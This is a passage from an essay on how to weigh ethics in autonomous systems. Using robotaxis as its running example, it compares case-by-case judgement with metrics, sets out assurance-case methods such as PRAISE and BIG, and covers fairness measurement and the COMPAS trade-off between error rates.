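Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he doesn't, so under standard risk analysis the manager should send him. Hansson claims only that a rational manager *may* refuse to do so, to avoid treating one person unfairly. That seems right, although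 refusing would lead to about nine more deaths on average, and the manager would have to justify it to the neighbours.

Hansson then looks for a rule that protects individuals without banning everything. If every risk had to bring a greater benefit to the person exposed to it, nobody could drive, because drivers endanger people who gain nothing from the journey. He therefore allows people to exchange risks. You may put me at risk by driving if I may do the same to you, and I might accept a factory near my home if people elsewhere accept the factories that make what I buy. But a system of exchanges could help one class enormously and leave another barely better off than it would be outside society. He therefore proposes, as a preliminary rule, that nobody should face a risk unless it is part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that ...".

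To apply this rule to robotaxis, a council would have to compare risks and benefits for each group, which requires more measurements than a total does. Medicine already has a stricter version. In *Weighing Risks and Benefits*, Hansson (2004) notes that ethical appraisals of clinical trials weigh each individual's risk against benefits to that same individual. So Hansson objects to totals rather than to numbers in general. The council would still have to judge how unequal the shares could be before they were no longer "equitable".

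### Cameras in the cabin

Another argument for judgement is that some values have no common scale. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, and they often support the claim with the small-improvement argument, associated with Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang.

Suppose a council is deciding whether robotaxis should have cameras in the cabin. With cameras, a remote operator can see that a passenger has collapsed and send an ambulance. Without them, passengers can talk, cry or sleep without anyone watching. The argument goes as follows:

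1. After careful thought, the council doesn't think that either design is better than the other.
2. The manufacturer then offers a slightly improved camera system that gets the ambulance there ten seconds sooner. This is clearly better than the original camera system.
3. If the original camera system and the private cabin had been exactly equal in value, the improved system would now have to be better than the private cabin.
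4. But the council still doesn't think it is better. Ten seconds isn't enough to settle the matter.
5. So the two original designs were not equal, and neither was better than the other.

For any two numbers, either one is greater or they are equal. If the council is right about the designs, no scale that gives each of them a single number can represent their value.

One reply is that the council doesn't know which design is better. People can be unsure which of two jars holds more sweets, and remain unsure after one sweet is added to a jar, even though each jar holds a definite number. Hesitation alone therefore doesn't prove incommensurability. It is less clear that there is a hidden fact about how privacy compares with rescue, and the council has no way of discovering any such fact.

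A better reply for someone who wants numbers is to use a range. Suppose the council thinks that saving a life is worth filming between one million and three million rides. If the cameras save one life for every 500,000 rides, the council should install them, and if they save one for every four million, it shouldn't. If they save one for every two million, the answer depends on which part of the range the council uses, and a slightly better camera won't change that. This reproduces the pattern in the small-improvement argument, so incommensurability doesn't make calculation useless. The council can settle the easy cases by calculation, but it has to use judgement in the hard ones, as it did when choosing the range.

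### Does every decision reveal an exchange rate?

The council still has to decide. If it installs cameras that save one life for every two million rides, an economist might say it has shown what it thinks a life is worth, whatever it says about incommensurable values. This is the previous section's argument about trade-offs hidden in software, applied to a whole deployment.

At most, the decision shows that the council values a life at two million filmed rides *or more*. To get a single rate, the economist needs more decisions, and they have to be consistent. Suppose the same council refuses to install microphones that would save one life for every million rides. If microphones and cameras are equally intrusive, this refusal implies that a life is worth one million rides *or less*, which contradicts the first decision.

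The economist can fairly point out that such inconsistency leads to avoidable deaths. If the two intrusions are alike, the council could replace the cameras with microphones and save twice as many people without recording any more rides. But the council may reply that being overheard is worse than being seen. If that is a good reason, the council was not inconsistent, because its two decisions were about different things. The calculation shows that the council needs a reason for treating the two intrusions differently, but it can't establish whether this one is good.

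Real policies look more like habits than a consistent set of rates. Hansson's *Weighing Risks and Benefits* argues that the different ways of weighing risk across policy areas seem to have come from traditional patterns of thought and social relations, not from deliberation about how to justify them. This makes it harder to infer a society's values from its past decisions. It also gives reason to doubt that unaided judgement has worked well, since those habits developed without anyone writing the rates down.

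A planner's cost function does contain exact rates. We can use these to predict what the car will do, but the cyclist is asking whether the car *should* do it. A company that installed cameras because they were cheap would reveal the same preference as one that had spent a year discussing them with passengers.

### How people were treated

Another argument for judgement is that the difference between those two companies matters in itself. Measures of outcomes record what happened to people, such as injuries and delays, but not whether anyone asked for their consent, told them the truth or listened to their objections.

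The encyclopedia's article discusses a case in which city officials have to remove hazardous waste, and some of it will escape into the air. If they warn the public, some people will ignore the warnings, go to look and damage their lungs. If they remove the waste in secret, fewer people will be hurt, but those people will have had no chance to protect themselves. Most people think the officials should give the warning, even though more people will be hurt. A robotaxi company could face a similar choice if publishing its test routes attracted teenagers who wanted to see whether the cars would stop for them.

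Hansson makes the general point that risks involve people who take them, run them or impose them on others. Risking your life to make my fortune is morally different from risking my own, even if the probability of death is the same. People who work on other dangerous technologies also treat consent as a separate question. *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection* (Shrader-Frechette and Persson, 2001) discusses stakeholder consent and due process separately from the conflict between equity and efficiency.

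Someone who favours numbers can reply that we can also measure how people are treated. A regulator could count public meetings, or test how many residents understood the leaflet about the trial. These figures would be useful, since a company that had held no meetings would find it hard to claim it had consulted anyone. But a company could hold forty meetings after signing the contracts. To find out whether the consultation was genuine, the regulator would have to ask whether any objection could have changed the plan.

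The lack of unanimous consent also can't be a decisive objection to a service. Hansson points out that if everyone had to agree to every risk, each of us could veto everybody else's driving and heating, and society would come to a halt. A city can't get the consent of every pedestrian before it admits a robotaxi. It could ask what people *would* agree to under fair conditions, but Hansson doubts that this gives a definite answer, because people in such conditions might follow different rules about risk. Lack of consent is still one reason against a service, though a weaker one if residents had a real say and the company changed its plans in response.

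### One principle in different places

People who agree on a principle may still find that it requires different things in different situations. Respecting a passenger's autonomy on a quiet street might mean stopping as soon as she presses the stop button. On a motorway, stopping in the lane could kill her, so respecting her wishes means taking her to the next safe place and telling her why. A robotaxi may give a blind person new freedom, while someone who loves driving may feel that a city that admits only driverless cars takes freedom away. A single score for "respect for autonomy" would have to cover all of these cases.

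What counts as fair also depends on context. In his 2018 slides *Computer Science meets Philosophy*, John Rushby suggests testing a system for bias by repeating its calculation with the people's ages, genders and races reassigned. The decision has to stay the same. Engineers can test this ethical requirement without measuring fairness on a scale. The test seems right for race, but a car that slows down more for a small child than for an adult would fail it on age. Most of us would want the car to do this, because children are more likely to run into the road.

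Engineers could write the context into the rule. For example, they could let an autonomous car consider age when it predicts how someone will move, but not when it decides how much that person's life matters. They already limit a system to an operational design domain, so they are used to requirements that hold only under stated conditions. Defenders of judgement answer that nobody can list all the conditions in advance, and that a person can recognise an exception no one had thought of.

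This answer is more convincing for the decision to deploy a service than for the car's behaviour on the road. A council can consider an unexpected feature of its city and change its mind about a licence, but the car has only a fraction of a second to act. Someone has to make the judgement beforehand and turn it into software, so even the firmest defenders of judgement end up with rules for the car's behaviour, and often with numbers.

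### An ethics process beside the engineering one

People who hold this view usually favour the parallel processes discussed at the York workshop, in which a separate ethics group works alongside the engineers.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes a three-step method. The analysts first identify who bears the risk, who benefits and who makes the decisions, allowing for people who have more than one role. They then classify the roles in more detail and look for ethically problematic combinations. Finally, they deliberate about these combinations, considering each individual's balance of risk and benefit, the distribution of both, people's rights and who has power over whom. In a robotaxi service, a passenger benefits and bears some risk. A pedestrian who never rides may bear risk without much benefit, and the operator's directors benefit and decide while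 bearing hardly any of the risk. The analysts would naturally start with the pedestrian and the directors.

An ethical impact assessment has a similar purpose. Before a system goes into service, the people responsible for it try to work out how it would affect others and what they value, preferably by asking them. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, separates broad values, such as dignity and care for others, from practical principles, such as fairness and transparency. An impact assessment examines a project in light of the values, and the project team provides evidence that it followed the principles. For example, a robotaxi company would discuss with disabled residents what dignity requires when a ramp fails, and would keep records of its ramp tests.

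Standards bodies have tried to make such work routine. The British Standards Institution (BSI) first published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in 2016 and replaced it with a new edition in March 2023. BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) covers "ethical hazards", which include psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones. Users identify the hazards, then try to eliminate them or reduce the risks they create, as safety engineers already do with a loose cable or a hot surface. In a robotaxi, for example, passengers might feel watched, and designers might add a shutter that passengers can close over the camera. BSI revised the guide to help users identify ethical risks better, and left the safety elements to safety standards.

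The engineering standard IEEE 7000, published in 2021, starts earlier in the design. The project team asks stakeholders which values the system could affect, ranks those values and turns them into requirements for the designers. The process is only partly parallel to the engineering work, because its results are supposed to end up in the engineers' specification. Somebody therefore has to translate a value such as privacy into something a designer can build, and many defenders of judgement distrust that step.

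There seems to be little public evidence on whether these processes lead to better systems. Guidance for approvers is also limited in places. *Consideration of ethical issues*, from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, asks developers to demonstrate that they have adequately addressed all relevant ethical issues, but in July 2024 its practical guidance on how to do so read only "To be determined".

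Critics worry that, without such guidance, a separate ethics process will produce empty statements of virtue. A company could write that it "takes the dignity of all road users seriously", and no inspector could show that this was false. BS 8611 doesn't remove the worry, because it is only guidance. A trade article on the first edition, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, notes that nobody can claim to comply with it, which means that nobody can be found non-compliant either.

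Numbers don't guarantee substance either, as VDE's grade for merely having fairness metrics showed. And a claim in words can be specific enough to be proved wrong. Suppose the company writes that wheelchair users object to ramps that open into traffic, that kerbside ramps would add forty seconds to other passengers' rides, and that it therefore chose kerbside ramps. Outsiders can check whether the ramps open onto the kerb, and can dispute whether the company has left out a stronger objection. Scanlon's theory helps here because it requires the company to name the people who object and compare their burden with the burdens under the alternatives. But a company can run an ethics process without being this specific, and it has an incentive to be vague.

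The other main objection is harder to answer, because it applies even if both groups do their work well. Porter and colleagues observe that work on trustworthy AI usually treats ethical requirements separately, and that people still need ways to reason about the tensions between them. In the cabin camera example, the engineers argue in their safety case that a remote operator can see when a passenger collapses. The ethics group recommends a shutter for privacy, and the company fits one. Each group has solved its own problem, but the operator can't see the cabin when the shutter is closed, so the claim in the safety case is now false.

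The company could give the ethics group a veto, but a veto on cameras might lead to deaths. It could let the engineers overrule the ethics group, but then the group could only advise. Or it could ask a single person or committee to consider both the rescue figures and the passengers' objections and decide about the shutter. A defender of judgement can accept this last arrangement, since the committee would still be judging. But the two processes would no longer be separate, and the committee would need a way to show how the figures and the objections together supported its decision.

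## The case for one argument that uses both

The robotaxi company did not notice that fitting a shutter to its cabin camera made a claim in its safety case false. People who favour a single argument would put the rescue figures and the privacy objections in one assurance case, so that whoever adds the shutter can see which claims depend on the camera.

### From ethical principles to design decisions

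*A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Menon and Alexander, 2017) proposed that developers write an "ethics case" to go with the safety case. British law requires developers to make a system's overall risk as low as reasonably practicable, but several designs can meet that standard while exposing different people to the risk. For example, developers could design a vehicle to keep closer to a small car than to a truck, or to keep closer to the truck because its occupants are less likely to be injured in a collision. The choice is partly ethical, and safety engineers had no standard place to record it.

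Menon and Alexander developed the idea further in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, where they describe ten "risk profiles", or policies about which risks to reduce first. Under the "severity" profile, developers concentrate on rare disasters such as multi-car collisions, and under the "exposure" profile they concentrate on protecting a chosen group, such as children. Two profiles with "fairness" in their names can lead to quite different designs. Under "fairness in improvement", developers try to reduce every risk by the same amount. Under "fairness in outcome", they reduce the highest risks first, so that people end up with more similar levels of risk.

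| | Cyclists | Pedestrians | Passengers | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 8 | 3 | 21 |
| Fairness in improvement | 8 | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| Fairness in outcome | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 |

The two autonomous designs have the same total, so a regulator who checked only the total could not tell them apart. But cyclists would prefer "fairness in outcome" and passengers would prefer "fairness in improvement". Whether equal improvements are fair is also debatable, because cutting everyone's risk by 2 removes two-thirds of the passengers' original risk but only a fifth of the cyclists'.

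The top claim of the ethics case is that the vehicle's behaviour is ethically appropriate for its environment. To support it, the developers show that their engineers followed a professional code of conduct. They also state the ethics the vehicle should follow and argue that these fit local law and social norms. They then use a risk profile to turn the ethics into design requirements and test whether the vehicle meets them. Finally, they look for conflicts that might emerge later, for example if the vehicle keeps learning after release.

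Suppose the developers start from the principle that the vehicle should avoid harming children. They would choose the exposure profile, which might lead them to buy sensors that are better at telling children from adults, and the safety case would include the detection rates from the sensor tests. A critic could ask what the developers have done to act on the principle, or why they chose those sensors.

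Writing the steps down also makes mistakes easier to find. Menon and Alexander define their "time-critical" profile as reducing immediate harms before future ones. But they illustrate it with developers who choose a fuel that may irritate people's lungs now to avoid one that may damage the environment later, which is the opposite priority. In a real ethics case, a reviewer could raise this mismatch as a defeater for the claim that the design reflects the profile.

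The method is better at showing that a vehicle follows its stated ethics than at showing that those ethics are right. Menon and Alexander allow developers to record selfish motives, such as wanting fewer accidents to protect the company's reputation, so that the public can see them. But a company has an incentive to record a nobler motive instead. The method is supposed to catch bad principles at the claim about law and social norms, which Menon and Alexander explain mainly in terms of what the public would reasonably expect. The public may not have settled expectations about a new kind of vehicle, and any expectations it does have may be unfair to a minority.

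Another ethics case from 2017 has a more modest goal. *Agent-centred Approach for Assuring Ethics in Dependable Service Systems* (Šljivo, Lisova and Afshar, 2017) aims to show that users know about a system's decisions and can judge them for themselves, not that the decisions are right. It rates the ethical sensitivity of each decision from 0 to 6. The rating rises with the user's ignorance of the decision. It is also higher for the system's decisions than for the user's own, and highest for decisions by third parties. If a car can switch off its self-driving mode and its owner has no idea that this might happen, the decision scores 5, regardless of how much harm it could do. The approach also covers only users, so it would require a robotaxi company to inform its passengers but not pedestrians.

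### How PRAISE works

PRAISE has the more demanding top claim that the use of the system will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. Porter and colleagues mean that nobody affected by the system could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The claim is about use because people can misuse a well-designed system, and using a system well cannot make up for unethical development.

Porter and colleagues organise the argument around four principles from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding unjustified harm), respect for human autonomy, and justice. Each principle has its own module, a self-contained part of the assurance case, and a module on transparency supports the rest. Munn has criticised ethical principles for AI as meaningless, isolated from engineers' work and toothless. Porter and colleagues reply that they have defined their terms and made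 room in the argument for trade-offs and detailed engineering work. Enforcing PRAISE would depend on regulators, who would have to require such a case before approving a system.

In the beneficence module, the team lists everyone who should gain from the service. For the robotaxis, Porter and colleagues suggest passengers, pedestrians and residents, workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. The team must establish what kind of benefit each group would get, how likely it is and how much it matters to them. It must also explain how it will check that the benefit lasts. The team records who gains what in a benefits matrix.

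The non-maleficence module works in the same way for hazards, with severity in place of importance. Besides collisions, the hazards include stress, invasions of privacy, exploitation in the supply chain, and harm to pedestrians who don't resemble the people in the training data. The team records the residual risks, those that remain after protective measures, in a second matrix. A camera shutter would change two of the passengers' entries, since it lowers the risk to their privacy and raises the risk that nobody notices a medical emergency. The team couldn't decide whether to fit the shutter from the matrix alone, but it would discover the conflict if it kept the matrix up to date.

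The autonomy module is about people's control over the system and over their own decisions. The team has to show that the robotaxis don't manipulate or deceive anyone, and that they respond to considerations that the people affected would endorse. For example, a passenger travelling alone at night might not want the car to pick up a drunk stag party. People should also be able to give or refuse informed consent, and to stop or avoid a malfunctioning vehicle. If asking everyone isn't feasible, Porter and colleagues would let a trustworthy regulator consent on their behalf. This is a large concession in a module about autonomy. The constraints that remain go into a third matrix.

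The transparency module covers the information people need to check all these claims, including information about the machine and about the decisions of the people who built it. Porter and colleagues draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for conversation to argue that this information should be truthful, relevant, in the right amount, and easy to understand. A company that published thousands of pages might fail this standard because the detail could distract readers from what matters.

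The team uses all three matrices in the justice module, which directly supports the top claim. It first removes problematic combinations of roles, an idea that Porter and colleagues take from Hansson's ethical risk analysis. No group may bear risk without any benefit. If a group bears risk for only a minimal benefit, the decision-makers must increase the benefit or compensate the group in some other way. No one who bears risk may face an undue constraint on their autonomy. The team can change the system, its intended use or its surroundings to fix these problems. If it can't, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that deploying the system would be unacceptable.

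The team then checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. Passengers as a whole might find travel more convenient while disabled passengers could not get into the cars. Residents on low incomes might have to go further to find affordable transport.

Specialists and the people affected, or representatives whom they trust, then discuss any distribution that passes these checks. Porter and colleagues propose that the group use reflective equilibrium, a method that Rawls made famous for working out principles of justice. The participants move back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles, and technical, financial and legal considerations. They adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise.

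In Porter and colleagues' illustration, taxi drivers might get retraining, and the designers might change parts of the service area to protect vulnerable pedestrians. The council might publish air-quality data and reconsider the service if air quality fell below an agreed threshold. This condition uses both judgement and numbers. The participants have to judge what air quality residents are entitled to, but once they have agreed on a threshold, a sensor can show whether the council has to reconsider the service.

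### One claim about pedestrians

PRAISE is easier to assess if we follow one claim from the top goal to the evidence. The claims in this example follow PRAISE, but the figures are invented. Suppose a council wants to know whether pedestrians would bear risk without benefit. Human drivers currently injure 40 pedestrians a year in the service area. The operator forecasts that, with the robotaxis on the road, human drivers would injure 34 and the robotaxis 4, for a total of 38.

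| Claim | Support | Number or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| The use of the robotaxis is ethically acceptable | Nobody could reasonably reject an equitable distribution | Judgement |
| The distribution of benefits, risks and constraints is equitable | Checks on roles and inequality, then agreement | Judgement |
| Pedestrians do not bear risk without benefit | Pedestrians' entries in the matrices | Judgement about what counts as enough benefit |
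| Pedestrians are likely to benefit | Forecast of 2 fewer injuries a year | Number |
| The benefit matters to pedestrians | Consultation with pedestrians | Judgement |
| The remaining risk to pedestrians is tolerable | Forecast of 4 injuries a year by robotaxis | Number, compared with a limit that somebody has to choose |
| The benefit will last | Injury records after the launch | Number |

If the forecast is right, pedestrians get some benefit. The council still has to judge whether 2 fewer injuries out of 40 is more than "minimal". If it isn't, the decision-makers owe pedestrians something else, such as safer crossings.

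The numerical evidence is also weaker than it looks. If injuries happen independently at a constant rate, the standard deviation of the yearly count is the square root of its average. A count that averages 40 will often be six higher or lower by chance, so the council could not detect a fall of 2 in one year's records. It would need about 78 years of records from before the launch and another 78 from after it for the expected difference to reach two standard errors, a common rough test. But anyone could count the injuries the robotaxis caused. Porter and colleagues quote Hansson's remark that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits", and this operator would struggle to show that the benefit was real.

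The claim also treats pedestrians as one group, so their entry would record a benefit even if injuries to wheelchair users rose. The team could give wheelchair users their own entry, and the check for entrenched inequality should prompt it to do so. But no team can write an entry for every resident, so somebody has to judge which differences between people matter.

Porter and colleagues say that the main practical limitation of PRAISE is measurement. They have not yet defined specific methods for it, and several qualitative parameters still need metrics. It is an open question how to measure non-financial benefits, non-physical harms and constraints on autonomy, or how to establish the right amount of information for the transparency module. Developers may also lack baseline figures from before a system went into service. They suggest recording these uncertainties in the matrices and considering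 them in the final discussion. This is honest, but it leaves the participants with a lot to settle, and in the pedestrian example they would be discussing a benefit that nobody could confirm.

### Connecting the ethics to the engineering

A claim such as "the hazards to pedestrians are under control" depends on a great deal of engineering, most of which PRAISE does not cover. In the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument, Habli and colleagues put PRAISE at the top and connect it to two levels of more technical arguments. The first level has one or more arguments about the safety of whole systems, such as a vehicle, both within and outside their intended operating conditions. The second has arguments about the AI models inside each system, with one template for models with a specific purpose, such as recognising pedestrians, and another for general-purpose models, such as large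 language models.

One of their examples is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment includes a drug that raises blood pressure, and a sudden change in its dose can cause serious harm. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. The developers changed the model's inputs and retrained it to minimise a formula that now included a penalty for large dose changes. The retrained model recommended a large change in 8% of cases.

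A reviewer can trace that penalty to a specific harm to patients, which is what Habli and colleagues want from an integrated argument. But the new figure is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. More tests could estimate it more precisely, but they couldn't show whether the benefits to patients justify the higher rate. The team would consider that question in the BIG argument's justice module, where it compares benefits and risks for everyone affected.

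An ethical failure can also make a system less safe. Habli and colleagues point out that human oversight is often a safety measure, and that it works only if people keep enough autonomy to question the machine. A design that discourages a nurse from challenging a recommendation is therefore a problem for safety engineers as well as ethicists. Two groups working separately could easily miss it, each assuming that the other had dealt with it.

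Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. They illustrate one possible method with a robot that helps people with limited mobility dress at home. The developers collect social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms from the people involved and write them as rules in a formal language, so they can analyse conflicts between the rules. The robot can control the curtains, so a rule about dignity might require it to close them before the user undresses. If another rule requires the robot to follow the user's instructions, the developers have to decide what it should do when the user wants the curtains open.

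### Letting the team choose the goal

Porter and colleagues distinguish top-down approaches, in which specialists fix the structure of the argument, from bottom-up ones, in which the people directly affected help to design it. They describe PRAISE as a hybrid, because they provide the template but want the people affected to help complete it and, if necessary, revise it. The Alan Turing Institute's Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), a method with an open-source tool for building assurance cases, leaves more of the structure to its users than PRAISE does. It has no fixed set of principles. The team chooses its own top-level goal, which could concern fairness, explainability, sustainability or accuracy, and then adds claims and evidence.

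In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) apply TEA to a digital twin of UK airspace. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical system that people can update with data from the original. This one comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, and is mainly for training and testing AI air traffic controllers. The argument's top-level goal is to show that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. Keane and colleagues divide the argument into four parts: the real-world data, the virtual airspace, the predictions of where aircraft will go, and the AI controllers that use them.

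Even this technical case contains a lot of judgement. Keane and colleagues use large language models to generate air traffic for training the AI controllers. They require a model to get basic features, such as the number of aircraft, right in 100% of their benchmark tests, and they record why they chose that threshold. For complicated requests that are hard to check automatically, they plan to have human controllers rate the results.

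The language models work with a simplified map whose grid points are 20 nautical miles apart. Keane and colleagues say they chose this spacing as a compromise between controllers' experience and what would let the models reasonably achieve the benchmarks. The horizontal separation standard for real aircraft in this airspace is five nautical miles, so a critic might ask how much a perfect score on the coarser map is worth. Having the reasons for the spacing in writing helps the critic.

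This case is a weak test of how TEA handles ethics, because Keane and colleagues leave ethics, safety, security and explainability for a possible extended case. The case is also unfinished. They don't yet claim to have shown that the twin is good enough, and for now they mainly set out the evidence they need to produce.

If residents care about something that fits badly under PRAISE's four principles, they could use TEA and make it the top-level goal. But a robotaxi company could use the same freedom to choose a goal to publish an excellent case for the accuracy of its maps and never discuss who bears the risk. A company that used PRAISE properly would have to discuss this, because the claim about justice is directly below the top goal.

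### Would it lead to better decisions?

There is little evidence that ethics assurance cases improve decisions. Porter and colleagues illustrated PRAISE with an imaginary service and said the next step was to work through examples for real systems. In 2025, Habli and colleagues still said that case studies of safety cases for actual AI systems were urgently needed. They also cite critics, such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who say that ordinary safety cases lack robust evidence too. If engineers can't show after six decades that the method works for physical hazards, they should be cautious about expecting it to work for fairness and dignity. The University of York nevertheless claims on its web page *The BIG Argument* that the approach "enables and supports the safe deployment of frontier AI models".

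The objection doesn't favour separate ethics processes, which lack such evidence too. It does mean supporters of PRAISE should test it, and Porter and colleagues suggest what to look for. Teams should be able to complete a case in practice, notice ethical issues that other methods would miss, and make concrete changes that lead to a fairer distribution. Researchers wouldn't need a real deployment to test whether teams notice more issues. They could write plans for an imaginary service with hidden conflicts, like the one between the camera and the shutter. Some teams would review the plans using PRAISE and others using separate safety and ethics reviews, and the researchers would count the conflicts each team found.

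Even a team that found every conflict might not be able to resolve them. A taxi drivers' representative might reject any plan that costs jobs, while a disabled resident might reject any plan that delays the service. Porter and colleagues say that participants reach reflective equilibrium when nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. This seems to let anyone who finds a compromise unpalatable block the decision.

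However, their definition of acceptability doesn't require everyone to agree. They note that people can object to anything, and that what matters is whether someone could reasonably object. A service could therefore be acceptable even if a participant in the discussion rejects it, and a reasonable objection from someone who wasn't there could make it unacceptable even if all the participants agree. It seems better to treat agreement as evidence for the top claim than as proof of it. An unresolved objection would then be a defeater that the company would have to answer in the assurance case. Somebody would still need the authority to decide whether the answer was good enough.

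Agreement is weaker evidence when some participants have much more power than others. Porter and colleagues warn that the people with "the deepest pockets" could dominate the discussion and keep rejecting any plan that didn't favour them. They consider using Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where participants imagine that they don't know their own place in society, but doubt that people could really deliberate this way. Instead, they recommend adequate representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on what the participants could justify to everyone affected.

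These measures would help during the discussion, but a company that draws up the list of affected groups can influence the result beforehand by leaving out people whose objections would be inconvenient. Porter and colleagues ask whether the list should include people who mine minerals for the hardware, or future generations, and they warn that a narrow scope could become "wilful myopia". If a group is left out of the matrices, they can't show that it has a problematic combination of roles, however badly the service affects it.

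The groups that do take part may also underestimate the risk they are accepting. Menon and Alexander suggest that people with less economic power are likely both to bear more of the risk from autonomous vehicles and to see these vehicles as safer than human drivers. If so, residents of a poor district might readily accept a service that they have good reason to reject.

A single assurance case lets outsiders challenge such omissions. The claim about justice covers *all* affected stakeholders, so anyone who can name a missing group has a defeater for that claim, and the top claim loses its support until the company responds. But outsiders must be able to read the case, and a company with something to hide would prefer to show it only to the regulator.

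## Whether a metric can capture an ethical property

An assurance case can contain both numbers and reasons, but a number supports an ethical claim only if it measures what the claim is about. A council told that its robotaxis have a "fairness ratio" of 1.1 needs to know how well that ratio measures fairness. Fairness is a good test case because engineers measure it more often than most other ethical properties.

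### Reliable measurements of the wrong thing

The fairness of a robotaxi service cannot be measured directly the way a car's speed can. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes fairness as an unobservable construct, like intelligence or socioeconomic status. To measure a construct, people choose something they can observe and assume that it is related to the construct. Jacobs and Wallach check such assumptions with two ideas from the social sciences. A metric is reliable if it gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. It has construct validity to the degree that it measures what people say it measures.

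Unreliable metrics are fairly easy to catch. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model rated at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. He is unlikely to have improved that much, so the model was probably faulty.

A metric that measures the wrong thing is harder to detect if it is reliable. American healthcare providers use models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex health problems. Many of these models use the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Cost is a reliable metric because two analysts adding up the same bills will get the same total. But patients who have trouble getting care have lower costs, however ill they are, and Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with similar needs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were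 Black.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Several of them would cause trouble for the metric discussed earlier, the ratio of injury rates between a city's poorest and richest districts:

- Content validity is about whether the metric covers everything relevant. The ratio leaves out how long people wait for a ride, and which people within each district get hurt.
- Discriminant validity is about whether the metric picks up something else by accident. A poor district with fast roads may have more injuries no matter who is driving.
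- Convergent validity is about agreement with other measures of the same thing. A second ratio based on the same police reports would agree with the first, but both would miss the injuries that nobody reported.
- Consequential validity is about what happens when people use the metric. The operator could meet the council's cap by refusing to serve the poorest district, which is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once it is a target.

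*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) credits Jacobs and Wallach with demonstrating that fairness metrics "routinely" measure something other than their targets. That is a little too strong, because Jacobs and Wallach's handful of well-known examples show that this can happen and can do serious harm, but not how often it happens.

People also disagree about what fairness is. Two engineers who argue about a formula may share an idea of fairness but disagree about how to measure it, or they may have different ideas of fairness. Better data can settle the argument only in the first case. Jacobs and Wallach think many debates about fairness formulas are really about values. They think people should argue about those values openly, because the mathematics makes the debates harder to follow for the people the systems affect.

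### When fairness criteria conflict

The best-known debate of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica complained that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants as high risk. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about as accurate for Black defendants as for white ones. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) explains how both could be right, using a formula that applies to any yes-or-no prediction.

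Suppose that a patrol robot at a railway station flags people who it predicts have no valid ticket, and an inspector then checks them. Four numbers describe how this works out for a group of passengers:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group with no ticket.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have no ticket.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of people without a ticket whom the robot fails to flag.
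- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a valid ticket whom the robot flags anyway.

The robot correctly flags a fraction *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group and wrongly flags a fraction (1 − *p*) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

(1 − *p*) × FPR = *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

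Given any three of these numbers, the formula usually determines the fourth. Suppose 10% of commuters and 30% of students have no ticket, and the robot has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both groups.

| | Commuters | Students |
|---|---|---|
| People in the station | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| No ticket | 100 | 300 |
| No ticket, and flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Valid ticket, but flagged | 20 | 60 |
| False-positive rate | 20/900 = 2.2% | 60/700 = 8.6% |

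The operator can truthfully say that, in each group, 80% of the robot's flags are correct and it catches 80% of the people without tickets. An honest student can still point out that the robot is almost four times as likely to flag her as it is to flag an honest commuter.

The operator could try to lower the students' false-positive rate to 2.2%. If the PPV stays at 0.8, the robot would have to miss about 79% of the students without tickets, compared with 20% of the commuters. If the FNR stays at 0.2 instead, the operator would need a more accurate robot, and about 94% of the flags on students would be correct, compared with 80% of those on commuters. The operator could also equalise the false-positive rates by making the robot flag more honest commuters, until their rate also reaches 8.6%. This would not help any students, and only about half of the flags on commuters would be correct.

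The conflict does not arise if the base rates are equal, and it hardly matters if they are close. With base rates of 10% and 11%, the false-positive rates would be 2.2% and 2.5%. The conflict also disappears if the robot never flags anyone with a valid ticket, since both false-positive rates are then zero. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg and colleagues, reaches a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. In this example, its three conditions are that a score of 30% means a 30% chance of having no ticket in every group, that people without a ticket have the same average score in every group, and that people with a ticket do too. No tool can meet all three unless the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect.

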